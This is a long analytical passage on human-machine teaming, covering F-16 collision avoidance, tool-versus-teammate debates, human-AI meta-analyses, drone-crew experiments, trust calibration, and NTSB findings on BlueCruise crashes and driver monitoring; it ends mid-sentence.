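The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS, is a hard test for both views. A pilot can fly a working aircraft into the ground because he is disoriented, absorbed in finding a target or unconscious from the force of a turn. When a crash is imminent, the system takes control for a few seconds without waiting for the pilot's agreement, flies the aircraft away from the ground and gives control back. It is credited with saving lives.

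The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. It also calculates how much room a recovery would need. It acts only when barely enough room is left, rolling the wings level and pulling the nose up.

An example with invented numbers shows why it can't ask for permission. Suppose an F-16 is 600 meters above flat ground, descending at 150 meters per second, and needs 350 meters to recover. The recovery has to begin within the next 250 meters, or about 1.7 seconds (250 ÷ 150). If the pilot needs two seconds to hear a question, understand it and answer, the aircraft will have dropped 300 meters, leaving too little height to recover. The committee's ratio of the time needed to resolve uncertainty to the time available would be about 1.2 (2 ÷ 1.7), when it should be well below 1. A computer that responds in a tenth of a second loses only 15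 meters.

The designers could have gained time for a conversation by making the system act earlier, but fighter pilots often fly low or dive toward the ground on purpose. In the example, a system that allowed five more seconds would step in 750 meters higher, where a pilot may be in full control and about to pull up.

The order of the system's design priorities reflects this problem. The first is to do no harm, the second is not to impede the pilot, and the third is to avoid a collision. Avoiding a collision is the system's purpose, but it comes last because a system that took control during a normal low pass could cause an accident. Pilots who expected it to do so would also want to switch it off, and once off it could not keep them from hitting the ground.

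These priorities also determine what kind of trust pilots need to have in the system. They have to believe it will stay out of the way when they are flying safely and act when they are not. They don't have to trust its judgment about the mission, because it makes none. Every uneventful flight gives a pilot some evidence that the system will stay out of the way, but almost none that it will act, because most pilots never come close enough to a crash to trigger it. Their confidence that it will act has to come from flight tests and other pilots' experiences.

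An activation does not always mean a life saved. The system very probably saved a pilot who was unconscious while the aircraft was heading for the ground, but a pilot who was awake and already starting to pull up might have survived without it. Investigators have to estimate what would have happened without the activation, and the flight data support that estimate far better in some cases than in others.

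On Shneiderman's axes, Auto GCAS belongs with the airbag, in the region of high automation and low human control that he reserves for rapid action. A single scale would describe it poorly, because the computer has nearly all the control during the recovery and almost none during the rest of the flight. Like MCAS, Auto GCAS moves the aircraft's controls without asking the pilot, so this feature alone can't distinguish a good system from a bad one. Auto GCAS intervenes briefly, for a purpose the pilot shares and knows about in advance.

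Auto GCAS counts against the claim that every machine needs more teamwork as it becomes more autonomous. It takes over the most important decision in the cockpit within a few seconds, and discussing that decision with the pilot would defeat the purpose. Johnson and Vera could fairly reply that they exempted the least complex systems and that Auto GCAS does one narrow job. But then the need for teamwork depends on the complexity of the job, not simply on how much authority the machine has.

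I would be wrong, though, to conclude that fighter jets in general need no teamwork.

Auto GCAS can work without teamwork because pilots almost always want to avoid the ground, one kind of maneuver is nearly always right, and the pilot regains control within seconds. Software that decided whether to break off an attack would have none of these advantages. It would need information about the pilot's goals, and the pilot would need to know what it was about to do. Auto GCAS therefore shows that autonomy doesn't always need teamwork, but it doesn't show that more open-ended work can be done without it.

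### Answers that depend on the situation

Researchers have not settled whether autonomy should be designed as a tool or a teammate. The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a set of essays on the question, *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025). In an earlier online discussion of it, Joseph Lyons, who helped introduce the idea of teammate-likeness, said that many machines are tools but may at times be "teammate-like". On that view, the same machine can change categories during a single work shift.

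Stephen Gilbert, who studies human-computer interaction at Iowa State University, told McCarthy that the labels aren't really helpful. He compared explaining an agent to introducing an uncle who has had a stroke. If you tell people that he understands everything but sometimes can't find a word, they adjust their expectations and wait for him to finish. Gilbert wants people to know what an agent can do for them and to them, along with its current plans, assumptions and reasoning. This is good advice for training, but before anyone can explain the pump to the staff, designers still have to decide whether it calls a second nurse.

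Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, call the debate "quite sterile" because it ignores real-world features that matter to practitioners. In *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate*, they propose the metaphor of a sidekick instead. A sidekick can take some initiative while someone else remains the lead, which fits many machines. Shneiderman would probably object, because he thinks appealing images like "sidekick" may mislead and disappoint users.

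In the workshop slides *Is the machine a partner or a tool?*, the engineer Guy André Boy (2022) distinguishes expected situations from unexpected ones. In expected situations, people follow procedures and machines follow automation. Boy describes procedures as the automation of people, and he considers both rigid. Unexpected situations call for problem solving, in which people and machines need more autonomy and someone has to coordinate them. Boy doesn't explicitly answer the question in his title, but his scheme suggests that a machine can be a tool for routine work and needs to be more of a partner when the routine fails.

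Boy's MOHICAN project tested ways to evaluate a virtual assistant in a simulated fighter cockpit. The researchers proposed to judge trust partly by what the pilot did with the assistant's information and by eye tracking, which shows whether he checked it. They judged collaboration by the quality of the assistant's feedback, the relief it gave the pilot and any discomfort it caused. These measures are useful whether the assistant is called a tool or a team member. In one simulated mission, a pilot's heart rate and an index of his workload correlated at 0.53, which Boy calls strong, but heart rate accounted for about 28 percent of the variation in the index. An assistant that used heart rate alone to decide when its pilot needed help would often be wrong.

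Boy's distinction also raises the question of who expects the situation. A pilot about to hit the ground has usually not expected it, but the designers of Auto GCAS expected it and worked out the response beforehand, so rigid automation suited the emergency. The choice between a tool and a team member would therefore depend on more specific features of the task than whether the situation is routine.

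| Feature of the task | Favors a tool | Favors a team member |
|---|---|---|
| Time to act | Too short for an exchange | Long enough to ask and answer |
| Information | The machine or the user has all that the decision needs | Each has something that the other lacks |
| Goal | Fixed and agreed in advance | Likely to change during the work |
| Right response | Designers can specify and test it beforehand | It depends on circumstances they can't list |
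| Noticing the need for help | The user can tell and ask | The user may not realize that help is needed |

The features can favor different designs. When the pain pump's signals conflict, the shortage of time is a reason for the pump to respond automatically, but the nurse's knowledge of the patient is a reason to consult her. The pump can do both by stopping the opioid first and asking her afterward. A short interruption does little harm, and she can reverse it.

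A driverless taxi approaching a fire hose poses a harder version of the problem, because stopping may block an ambulance. If no immediate action is both safe and easy to reverse, the designers can't have the taxi act first and consult the remote worker later. They have to give the taxi and the worker a way to share information before the taxi reaches the hose, or keep the taxi off streets where such a choice is likely.

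## What experiments with human-machine teams have found

Researchers can compare people working with a machine to people working alone, to either the person or the machine alone (whichever does better), or to people working with an equally capable machine that has no teamwork features. The same machine can do well in one comparison and poorly in another. Only the last comparison gives direct evidence about whether to build a team member or a tool.

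*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. An AI system was right 73 percent of the time and people were right 55 percent of the time. When people saw the AI's predictions and made the final decision, they were right 69 percent of the time, 14 points better than people alone but 4 points worse than the AI alone. The experimenters used the same setup to test how well people identified birds in photographs. The AI was right 73 percent of the time, people were right 81 percent of the time, and people with the AI were right 90 percent of the time, better than either alone.

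Neither result shows whether teamwork features help. To test this, experimenters would have to hold the AI's accuracy at 73 percent and change only how it worked with people, for example by having one version point out the reviews it was likely to misjudge. For the hospital pain pump, the equivalent test would compare two pumps that had the same sensors and the same estimate of oversedation but differed in whether they asked the nurse questions.

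### People and AI together, and each alone

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combines the results of 106 experiments into one estimate. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and most tested AI that classified or predicted things rather than generating text or images. Because the experiments scored performance in different ways, they converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

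People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 on this measure (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would score higher than about 74 percent of people without it. But the combination did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone, by 0.23 (interval 0.07 to 0.39). This second comparison is slightly biased against the combination when people and AI are about equally good, because whichever happens to score higher in an experiment becomes the baseline.

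The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI, which fits the results for the birds and the hotel reviews.

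Experiments with generative AI show the same overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with generative AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.61). Only 54 experiments also measured the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced this deficit to 0.20.

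There are reasons to be cautious about this newer estimate. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers' final human check covered only 30 papers at each stage. Gains over people alone tended to be larger in smaller experiments, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of the models in it are probably older than those now in use.

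It found that gains over people alone were larger when people and AI handled different parts of the task (p = 0.005), and that these combinations also compared better with the stronger partner working alone (p = 0.031). A distinct role is part of the usual definition of a team member, but a phone camera also divides the work with its user, and Shneiderman counts that as good tool design. The results also come from comparing different experiments, which may have differed in many other ways. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned separate subtasks in advance, and their average advantage of 0.22 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

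The 2026 analysis also found that people gained more from AI that explained its output (p = 0.002), whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect. Generative models may produce more useful explanations than older systems did, or the experiments with explanations may have used easier tasks or better models. The researchers tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the results as ideas for new experiments.

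Average accuracy, as measured on the hotel reviews, isn't enough to decide whether the more accurate partner should work alone in a safety-critical system, because some errors do more harm than others. For example, a pain pump might judge 97 of 100 cases correctly alone and 95 with a nurse. If the pump's three errors alone are all missed overdoses, and the five errors with the nurse are all needless interruptions of the drug, the pump is safer with the nurse. Vaccaro and colleagues note that law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation. In that case, a hospital mainly needs to know whether nurses do better with the pump than without it.

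### A software pilot in a drone crew

An AI system that advises one person has little role in a team. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues, 2022) reviews the experiments on people and autonomous machines working together, and sorts them by research setting, outcome measure and main finding. It doesn't estimate one overall effect, so the details of individual experiments matter.

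Nancy Cooke, who led the human-system panel at the 2019 workshop, and her colleagues Mustafa Demir and Nathan McNeese ran the best-known series of experiments. In these, a navigator, a pilot and a photographer operate a simulated drone. The navigator tells the pilot about the next target and any limits on speed and altitude. The pilot and the photographer agree on a speed and altitude that suit the camera, and the photographer then tells the other two whether the picture is good. None of them can do the job alone, and late information delays the whole crew.

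Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, replaced the pilot with software from the Air Force Research Laboratory that simulated human thinking. It communicated by text chat and had a vocabulary of 58,000 words, but had trouble with the variety of ordinary messages, so the researchers gave the human crew members a template for writing to it.

Thirty crews took part, ten in each of three conditions. The pilot was the software in one condition, a novice human in another, and an experimenter in the third, who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right time. The participants were students, and each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes in a single seven-hour session. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) later published the three-way comparison in a journal article, *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*.

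| Average result | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Experimenter as pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score (maximum 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (maximum 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency in photographing each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

Mission scores did not differ significantly between crews with the software pilot and crews with a novice (p = 0.178). Cooke and colleagues describe the two as performing equally well, but a nonsignificant difference does not show that they were equal. With ten crews in each condition, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is roughly 125 points, or half of the novice crews' average score.

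The difference in efficiency was clearer, and the National Academies committee attributes it to coordination. The software didn't provide information until the other crew members asked for it, and each request delayed the photograph. People also began to communicate the way the software did, and coordination deteriorated across the crew.

The message counts only partly support this account. Crews with the software pilot gave the fewest status updates and repeated their requests most often. In novice crews, questions about other members' status fell from about 14 in the first mission to 7 in the last, as people learned to volunteer information. In crews with the software pilot, the number stayed between 5 and 6, which shows no learning but is lower than the novice crews' count in any mission.

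The most useful result for assurance may be one that the researchers mention only when describing the software. The software pilot scored 889, well above the human pilots' average, in 120 test runs with simple programs playing the other crew members. With real people, it scored 608. An engineer who saw only the first tests could have accurately reported that it flew better than a novice, but would not have known that its score fell when it worked with people.

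In four of the 50 missions, technical problems left the software pilot unresponsive, even when people sent it timely, correctly formatted messages. The researchers treated these missions as missing data and estimated their scores statistically. That makes sense in a study of how crews coordinate, since researchers can learn little about coordination from a crashed program. A safety engineer would count them as failures, because a pilot that stops answering in 8 percent of missions is unfit to fly, whatever its average score.

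The crews with an experimenter as pilot are a closer test of teamwork features. One person who shared information at the right moment seems to have improved the whole crew. However, the experimenter also flew better than the novices, so the experiment can't separate the effects of communication and flying skill. The National Academies committee cites the result as evidence that a synthetic teammate can coach a crew, although the coach in this experiment was human.

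### Changing only what the crew believes

If the word "teammate" changes how people work, experimenters should be able to detect the effect by changing only the word. Cooke and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind before they tested the software pilot. In every crew, a human participant flew the drone from a separate room. The researchers told half the crews that the pilot was a computer and the other half that it was a person at another site.

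Twenty crews completed the experiment, ten in each condition. Average mission scores were almost identical, at 256 for crews who had heard that the pilot was a computer and 259 for the others (p = 0.94). The two groups also sent similar numbers of messages, and observers rated their teamwork about the same.

Navigators and photographers who had heard that the pilot was a computer were more likely to call it a good team member (p = 0.003) and to want the same pilot again (p = 0.002). They also reported a lower workload by the last mission. They made 696 suggestions to other crew members, compared with 511 in the other group. Cooke and colleagues inferred that people feel a greater need to control a machine, but the difference in suggestions was not significant (p = 0.45), so a few talkative crews could have produced it.

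The deception may not have worked, either. When asked afterward, 90 percent of the people who had been told the pilot was a computer said they had at some point suspected it was human, though the researchers think the question itself prompted many of these answers. If people did see through the deception, both groups would have believed much the same thing, and similar scores would be expected.

The null result also depends on the measure. The 2016 report left out the scores for individual targets. Cooke's group later reported that crews who thought the pilot was a computer planned less and photographed targets less efficiently. If that finding holds up, the belief affected parts of the work that the overall mission score was too coarse to measure.

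This experiment compared the labels "computer" and "person", rather than "tool" and "teammate". A nurse already knows her pump is a machine, and the open question is whether calling it a teammate makes her check the patient less often. An experimenter could give two groups of nurses the same pump, introduce it as "your monitoring tool" to one group and "your monitoring teammate" to the other, and count how often each group checks the patient. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take about 64 nurses in each group, so a null result from ten crews per condition would not rule out an effect large enough to matter on a ward.

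### Crews whose machine fails

Crews that flew with the software pilot worked mostly under normal conditions, with occasional surprises such as a new target. In later experiments, the researchers made equipment fail on purpose. They also replaced the software with an experimenter who played an AI pilot, a method called "Wizard of Oz". This let them control when and how the pilot failed.

*Communication Strategies in Human-Autonomy Teams During Technological Failures* compares low-, medium- and high-performing crews during two kinds of failure. An automation failure put wrong information on a crew member's display, for example about the next point on the route. An autonomy failure affected the autonomous pilot and was harder to overcome. The best crews adapted their communication to the difficulty of the failure more closely than the others, and only the most severe failures required more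 efficient communication.

Requests for information were particularly important to success during failures. In the earlier experiments, frequent requests had been a sign of poor coordination, because good crews volunteered information before anyone asked. Both findings can be true, because a crew that knows what to expect can send information ahead of time. When the pilot malfunctions, nobody knows what the others are missing, and asking is the quickest way to find out. A machine that has learned to avoid questions because they slow routine work could be a poor partner in an emergency.

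A related trial tested two kinds of training with 30 crews of three, again with a person playing the autonomous pilot. Some crews practiced with a pilot who exchanged information at the right time, on the theory that the rest of the crew would pick up the habit. Other crews learned about the pilot's shortcomings so that they would trust it to the right degree, and a control group received neither training. All the crews then flew missions with both kinds of failure.

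The crews with coordination training volunteered information more often relative to the number of requests, photographed targets faster and overcame more autonomy failures. Crews that had learned about the pilot's shortcomings reported steadier trust in it but performed no better than the control group.

This is stronger evidence for teamwork than the three-way comparison of pilots, because the researchers varied the training rather than the pilot's flying skill. It suggests that communication habits can improve a crew's results without a better machine, but it doesn't show that the machine must supply those habits. A designer who prefers tools could argue that the people learned to coordinate better, and that a checklist or a well-designed display might have taught them the same thing.

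*Teammates Instead of Tools* tests the difference between teammates and tools less directly than its title suggests. Participants supervised four software agents that searched for targets, and each participant worked at four levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the participant made every identification. At the highest, the agents acted first and the participant could change the decision afterward. These levels differ in who decides, but both a tool and a teammate can operate at any of them. For example, an airbag is a tool even though it deploys without human input, and a junior colleague who may only make suggestions is still a member of the team.

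A direct test would start with one machine and add teamwork features one at a time. In the drone task, for example, every crew could have an autopilot with the same flying skill. For some crews it would only answer questions, and for others it would also announce its speed and altitude before each target. A third version could detect that the photographer had not replied and ask again. If crews whose autopilot volunteered information overcame more failures, better flying could not explain the improvement. Having more information on the screen still might, so another group should see the same facts on a silent display. That comparison would test Shneiderman's claim that tool designs can provide the same help.

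### From student crews to wards and cockpits

Even a clear result from the drone task would need careful interpretation before a hospital could use it. Most participants in the experiment with the software pilot were in their twenties, and they had never worked with it before that day. A nurse may work with the same pump for years, but the National Academies committee notes that research on teams has mostly studied groups that work together for hours, usually in one place and with a fixed structure.

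Longer exposure could narrow or widen the software pilot's disadvantage. People might learn how the software pilot behaves and stop waiting for information that it never sends unprompted. But they might also get used to it working well and lose the skills they need when it fails. Five missions in one day are too few to show which effect would be larger.

The size of an effect can also depend on the type of participant. In the 2026 meta-analysis, crowdworkers, who are paid to do small online tasks, tended to benefit less from AI than other participants (p < 0.001). Nurses differ from both groups in training and in the consequences they would face for a mistake. They also have other patients to look after, whereas the drone crews had a single job.

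Another limit is that the teams used text chat, so findings about who should volunteer information apply only where there is time to read it. Cooke's group switched from voice to text partly because the software handled text better. In an experiment with 20 all-human crews, crew members took an average of 10.5 seconds to open a message after it was sent. That delay hardly matters when a target is minutes away, and the crews using text did not score significantly worse than those using voice. But in the example of the F-16 diving toward the ground, the pilot had about 1.7 seconds.

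In some experiments, a person plays the part of the machine. That person understands ordinary language, knows what the crew is trying to do and fails only when the script requires it. A real system can misread a message that any person would understand, or give a wrong answer with no sign of error. These experiments are therefore better for studying how people respond to a failure they can recognize than for estimating how often they will recognize one. The 2026 meta-analysis excluded such experiments, so its averages describe real AI systems, though across a mix of tasks in which lives are mostly not at stake.

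The software pilot is also outdated, so the 2016 scores are a poor predictor of how a modern system would perform. Current language models can interpret messages that the software pilot could not, and crews would no longer need a template. Anticipating that a photographer will need the altitude in 20 seconds is a separate ability, which experimenters would have to test on its own.

Reviewers have begun to apply these results to other settings. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* draws on the drone studies to describe ships controlled from shore, and suggests that crews with autonomous members may be more rigid than human crews when something unexpected happens. This warning is reasonable for ship designers to investigate, but ship operators have different training and a different pace of work from the drone crews, and how rigid a crew becomes may depend on the particular software.

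Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 studies of human-AI teaming published from 2015 to 2025 and found the evidence scattered across fields that use different concepts. They point out that this makes the findings hard to apply to robots, whose physical bodies make coordination and safety more immediate concerns.

The software pilot shows that a machine that does well with simulated partners will not necessarily do well with people. One good counterexample is enough to refute a general assumption, so engineers on any safety-critical project can apply this finding by testing with real operators. The size of an effect is much less likely to hold in other settings. Coordination training helped student crews respond to emergencies faster, but nobody should expect the same proportional improvement in a hospital.

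A hospital could start by testing the pain pump with working nurses in a simulated ward, each caring for several patients over several weeks. Half would use the pump that asks questions, and half would use one with the same sensors, estimate and automatic stop but no questions. The testers would stage failures at the limits of what the pump can handle and measure how long each patient went without proper attention. With about 64 nurses in each group, they could detect a moderate difference in response time, but they could not measure the rate of a very rare fatal error because it might never occur during the trial.

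## Trust, reliance and the display of a machine's limits

A nurse who works with a pain pump for a year will form an opinion of it, and that opinion will affect how often she checks her patients. Whether this makes the ward safer depends on how well the pump works. Trustworthiness is how dependably a machine does its job in a given context. Trust is a person's attitude toward the machine, and reliance is what the person does with its output.

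Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the one relying on the agent could be harmed. In one study they review, when a car navigation aid made errors, drivers lost more trust in it in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. A nurse may trust the pump's estimate but have no time to read it, or doubt the estimate but follow it because she doubts herself more. A tester who wants to know whether nurses will check the patient therefore has to watch them, because a questionnaire measures only their attitude.

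Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust can lead to misuse, in which people rely on a machine where they shouldn't, often without realizing it. After the automated navigation on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, and it ran aground. Distrust can lead to disuse, in which people reject a machine that would have helped them, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers.

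Trust has to be calibrated in detail as well as on average. Lee and See use "resolution" for how far trust changes when a machine's capability changes, and "specificity" for how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A nurse whose trust is specific might believe the pump's oxygen reading but doubt its estimate of sedation, and doubt that estimate more once the patient starts receiving extra oxygen. People can make such distinctions, as in experiments with simulated industrial plants, where a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

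Trust depends heavily on a machine's worst behavior and on people's first experiences with it, not only on its average performance. A small fault with unpredictable results can reduce trust more than a large, constant error, which operators can learn to work around. If the pump's first version gives poor estimates, nurses may keep ignoring its estimates even after a later version makes them much better.

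A hospital also cannot solve the problem by choosing skeptical staff. One experiment measured people's general tendency to trust automation and then had them monitor an automated system of constant reliability. Those with a high tendency to trust detected 53.4 percent of its failures, while the others detected 18.7 percent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, but they call for more research on this.

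### When 15 percent of alarms are real

Rare hazards make it difficult to calibrate trust in a detector, even one that seems accurate. Suppose an operator monitors a system for 10,000 periods, and 100 of them contain a hazard. The detector catches 90 of the hazards and misses 10. It also raises false alarms in 5 percent of the other 9,900 periods, or 495 times. Of the 585 alarms, only about 15 percent are real (90 ÷ 585).

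The table compares what happens if the operator obeys every alarm, ignores every alarm, or checks each one for two minutes before acting. It assumes that the checks are always right and that the delay does no harm.

| Operator's policy | Hazards handled | Hazards missed | Needless responses | Time spent checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey every alarm | 90 | 10 | 495 | None |
| Ignore every alarm | 0 | 100 | 0 | None |
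| Check every alarm | 90 | 10 | 0 | 19.5 hours |

The best policy depends on how bad a missed hazard, a needless response and a check each are. Obeying prevents 90 harms but causes 495 needless responses, so it beats ignoring the alarms if a missed hazard is more than 5.5 times as bad as a needless response (495 ÷ 90). Checking beats obeying if one check is less than about 85 percent as bad as a needless response (495 ÷ 585). The pain pump can obey its own alarm and let the nurse check afterward, because a needless pause does little harm. A car that brakes hard on a highway because of a false alarm may cause a crash behind it, so its designers have more reason to limit automatic braking.

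An operator with calibrated trust can correctly believe that an alarm is probably false and still be right to check every one. If she responded to a random 15 percent of the alarms, she would check about 90, of which about 14 would be real, and would leave 86 of the 100 hazards unattended.

She should trust the detector's silence much more than its alarms, because only 10 of the 9,415 silent periods contain a hazard. A single rating of her trust in the detector would combine low trust in its alarms with very high trust in its silence.

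Raising her trust could therefore help or harm. If she has been ignoring the alarms, trusting them more could lead her to deal with up to 90 hazards. But suppose she already responds to alarms and also looks around during quiet periods, and finds six of the ten hazards that the detector misses. If a training course persuades her that the detector is excellent and she stops looking, she will miss all ten instead of four, although the detector hasn't changed. This is why Lee and See advise engineers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

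The right level of trust also changes from site to site. If only 10 of the 10,000 periods at another site contained a hazard, the same detector would give 9 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms would be real. An operator who moved between the two sites would need to know this, and she couldn't work it out from the detector's accuracy figures alone.

### What a display can reveal

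Transparency is the degree to which operators can see what a machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. The researcher Jessie Chen separates these into three levels. For the pain pump, the first level shows that it has stopped the opioid. The second gives its reason, which is that the patient's breathing has slowed for ten minutes while his blood oxygen has fallen. The third projects that his oxygen will probably keep falling for two more minutes, though a loose sensor makes this forecast uncertain.

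Each level can expose a different mistake. The pump's current action shows a nurse that the drug is off when she thought it was on. Its reasoning may show her that it is misreading a loose sensor as failing breathing. Its projection shows her whether she has time to finish with another patient. Humphrey and colleagues report that the 2019 workshop panel, which included Chen, said a lack of transparency harms people's awareness of the situation. The panel also wanted machines to recognize their own limits and when to ask questions.

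A display could cover all three levels and still leave out how often the pump has been wrong. Lee and See recommend showing a machine's past performance and how it varied with the situation, along with its purpose and intermediate results that operators can understand. They also suggest that a simpler, less capable machine may sometimes be better because people can tell when to rely on it.

Experiments in their review show that information about reliability can improve people's decisions. When a display used brightness to show how reliable each source was, participants gave the reliable sources more weight. In another study, knowing that a display of predicted aircraft paths was only partly reliable helped pilots divide their attention suitably between the predictions and the raw data.

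More detail in a display can also encourage over-reliance. Participants searching for targets trusted and relied on an automated cue more when the images looked more realistic. Pilots were more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. A more detailed picture doesn't make the advice more accurate. Before designers count an addition to the display as transparency, they should test whether it helps people notice errors.

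Lee and See report that the amount of information has to suit the time available for the decision. If the operator in the alarm example spent 12 seconds reading an explanation of each alarm, the 585 explanations would take her almost two hours. A designer might show the action immediately and keep the reasons one touch away, but an operator in a hurry might then never read them.

The evidence on explanations is mixed, as the two meta-analyses by Vaccaro's group showed. Average performance can improve even as over-reliance increases. Suppose an AI system is right in 80 of 100 cases, and people always find the right answer when they reject a wrong one but always go wrong when they reject a right one. Without explanations, they accept 70 percent of the system's right answers and half of its wrong ones, so they decide 66 cases correctly (56 + 10). With persuasive explanations, they accept 90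 percent of the right answers and 80 percent of the wrong ones, so they decide 76 correctly (72 + 4).

The explanations have improved accuracy by ten points, but people now accept 16 wrong answers instead of 10. If each accepted wrong answer is a missed overdose, the ward has become more dangerous. An experiment on explanations in a safety-critical system should therefore report how often people accept right answers and, separately, how often they accept wrong ones.

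A machine can also display how confident it is. Its confidence is calibrated if, for example, it is right in about 90 percent of the cases where it displays 90 percent confidence. But suppose the pump displays 90 percent confidence for 200 patients and is correct for 180 of them, and all 20 errors occur among the 40 patients receiving extra oxygen. The pump is calibrated overall but right only half the time for patients on extra oxygen, so the nurse needs the figure for patients like the one she is treating.

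### Social cues and unnoticed dependence

Building a machine as a team member gives designers more ways to raise trust without improving the machine. Lee and See cite research in which advice from software tended to appeal to dominant users when it was worded "You should definitely do this" and to submissive users when it was worded "Perhaps you should do this." The wording changed how people received the advice without making the advice any better. A pump that matched its wording to each nurse's personality might please everyone on the ward and lead them all to trust it too much.

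Lee and See also warn that a machine that converses like a person may create false expectations and therefore inappropriate trust. Conversation is useful when it informs people of the machine's limits. If a pump reports that it can't interpret a patient's breathing while the patient is talking, the nurse has a reason to check the patient herself, provided that testers have confirmed this limit. The National Academies committee, which favors treating AI systems as teammates, doubts that people and AI together will outperform either alone unless people can develop appropriate trust in the AI.

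People may come to depend on a tool without ever deciding to trust it. Someone who uses a reliable tool every day has little reason to think about its limits and may gradually stop checking its work. In experiments that Lee and See review, people who monitored highly reliable automation while doing several other tasks often missed its failures. When monitoring was their only task, they detected almost all of them. Researchers got the same results when they repeated the work with highly experienced pilots, and then with infrequent faults.

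One remedy was to have people occasionally do the automated task themselves. In a simulated flight, participants steered, managed fuel and monitored an automated display of engine status. Those who had to do the engine monitoring themselves for ten minutes were substantially better afterward at detecting failures of the automation. Similarly, a hospital could occasionally ask nurses to judge a patient's sedation before they see the pump's estimate.

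Tests should cover both the effect of social cues and unnoticed dependence, whether the machine is considered a tool or a teammate. To measure the effect of social cues, testers can give two groups the same machine, with a friendly voice for only one group, and compare how often each group accepts its errors. To find unnoticed dependence, they can stage a failure after a long uneventful period, when users who have stopped checking are most likely to miss it.

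### A car that usually copes

Partial driving automation, which engineers call Level 2, steers a car and controls its speed, while the driver has to watch the road and take over when the system fails. It is a tool because it serves the driver's goal and leaves the driver responsible, but it also requires the driver to monitor a machine that rarely needs help.

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines two crashes in early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es using Ford's BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles at night. In San Antonio, a Ford traveling at 74.7 miles per hour hit a Honda that had stopped in the center lane, killing the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia, a Ford traveling at about 72 miles per hour in a 45-mile-per-hour work zone killed two people. In both crashes,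 neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away.

Concern about false alarms had shaped the cars' behavior. Ford designed the cruise control so that, above 65 miles per hour, it does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. The sensors can mistake signs and overpasses for stopped cars, and sudden braking would endanger the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, can respond at those speeds but needs a high level of certainty. In Philadelphia it did not activate, and the car requested a collision warning no more than 0.2 seconds before impact.

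The owner's manual does not mention the 65-mile-per-hour limit, so drivers could not have learned about it there. In 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an engineering analysis of BlueCruise after studying crashes and complaints. Drivers often reported that the cruise control had unexpectedly failed to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle, forcing them or the emergency braking system to brake hard. A display could warn drivers of the limit, but they would soon stop noticing a warning that appeared throughout every highway trip.

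The NTSB also concluded that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either fatal crash. Drivers revise their understanding of a system as they use it, and after many uneventful miles on a straight road they can come to believe that it needs no supervision. As with the F-16's collision avoidance, ordinary use provides little evidence about the rare case that matters most.

### A camera that watches the driver

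BlueCruise uses a camera to check where the driver is looking. It issues an alert after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road, but a forward glance of only 0.2 seconds resets the timer. A driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and glance up for 0.2 without ever triggering an alert, while watching the road only 4 percent of the time.

In the five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the car covered about 550 feet. The driver looked mainly at the center screen, where the navigation appeared, and looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He had received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and the NTSB calculated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Yet during the final five seconds the monitoring system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and showing him that confidence would have made things worse.

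The Philadelphia driver seemed to be looking ahead, but she was probably using a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone there. The camera system consistently recorded him as looking through the windshield. Speeding and alcohol impairment, possibly made worse by cannabis, also contributed to the crash, so a better camera might not have prevented it.

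Stricter rules exist in Europe. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, requires the following for its top ratings.

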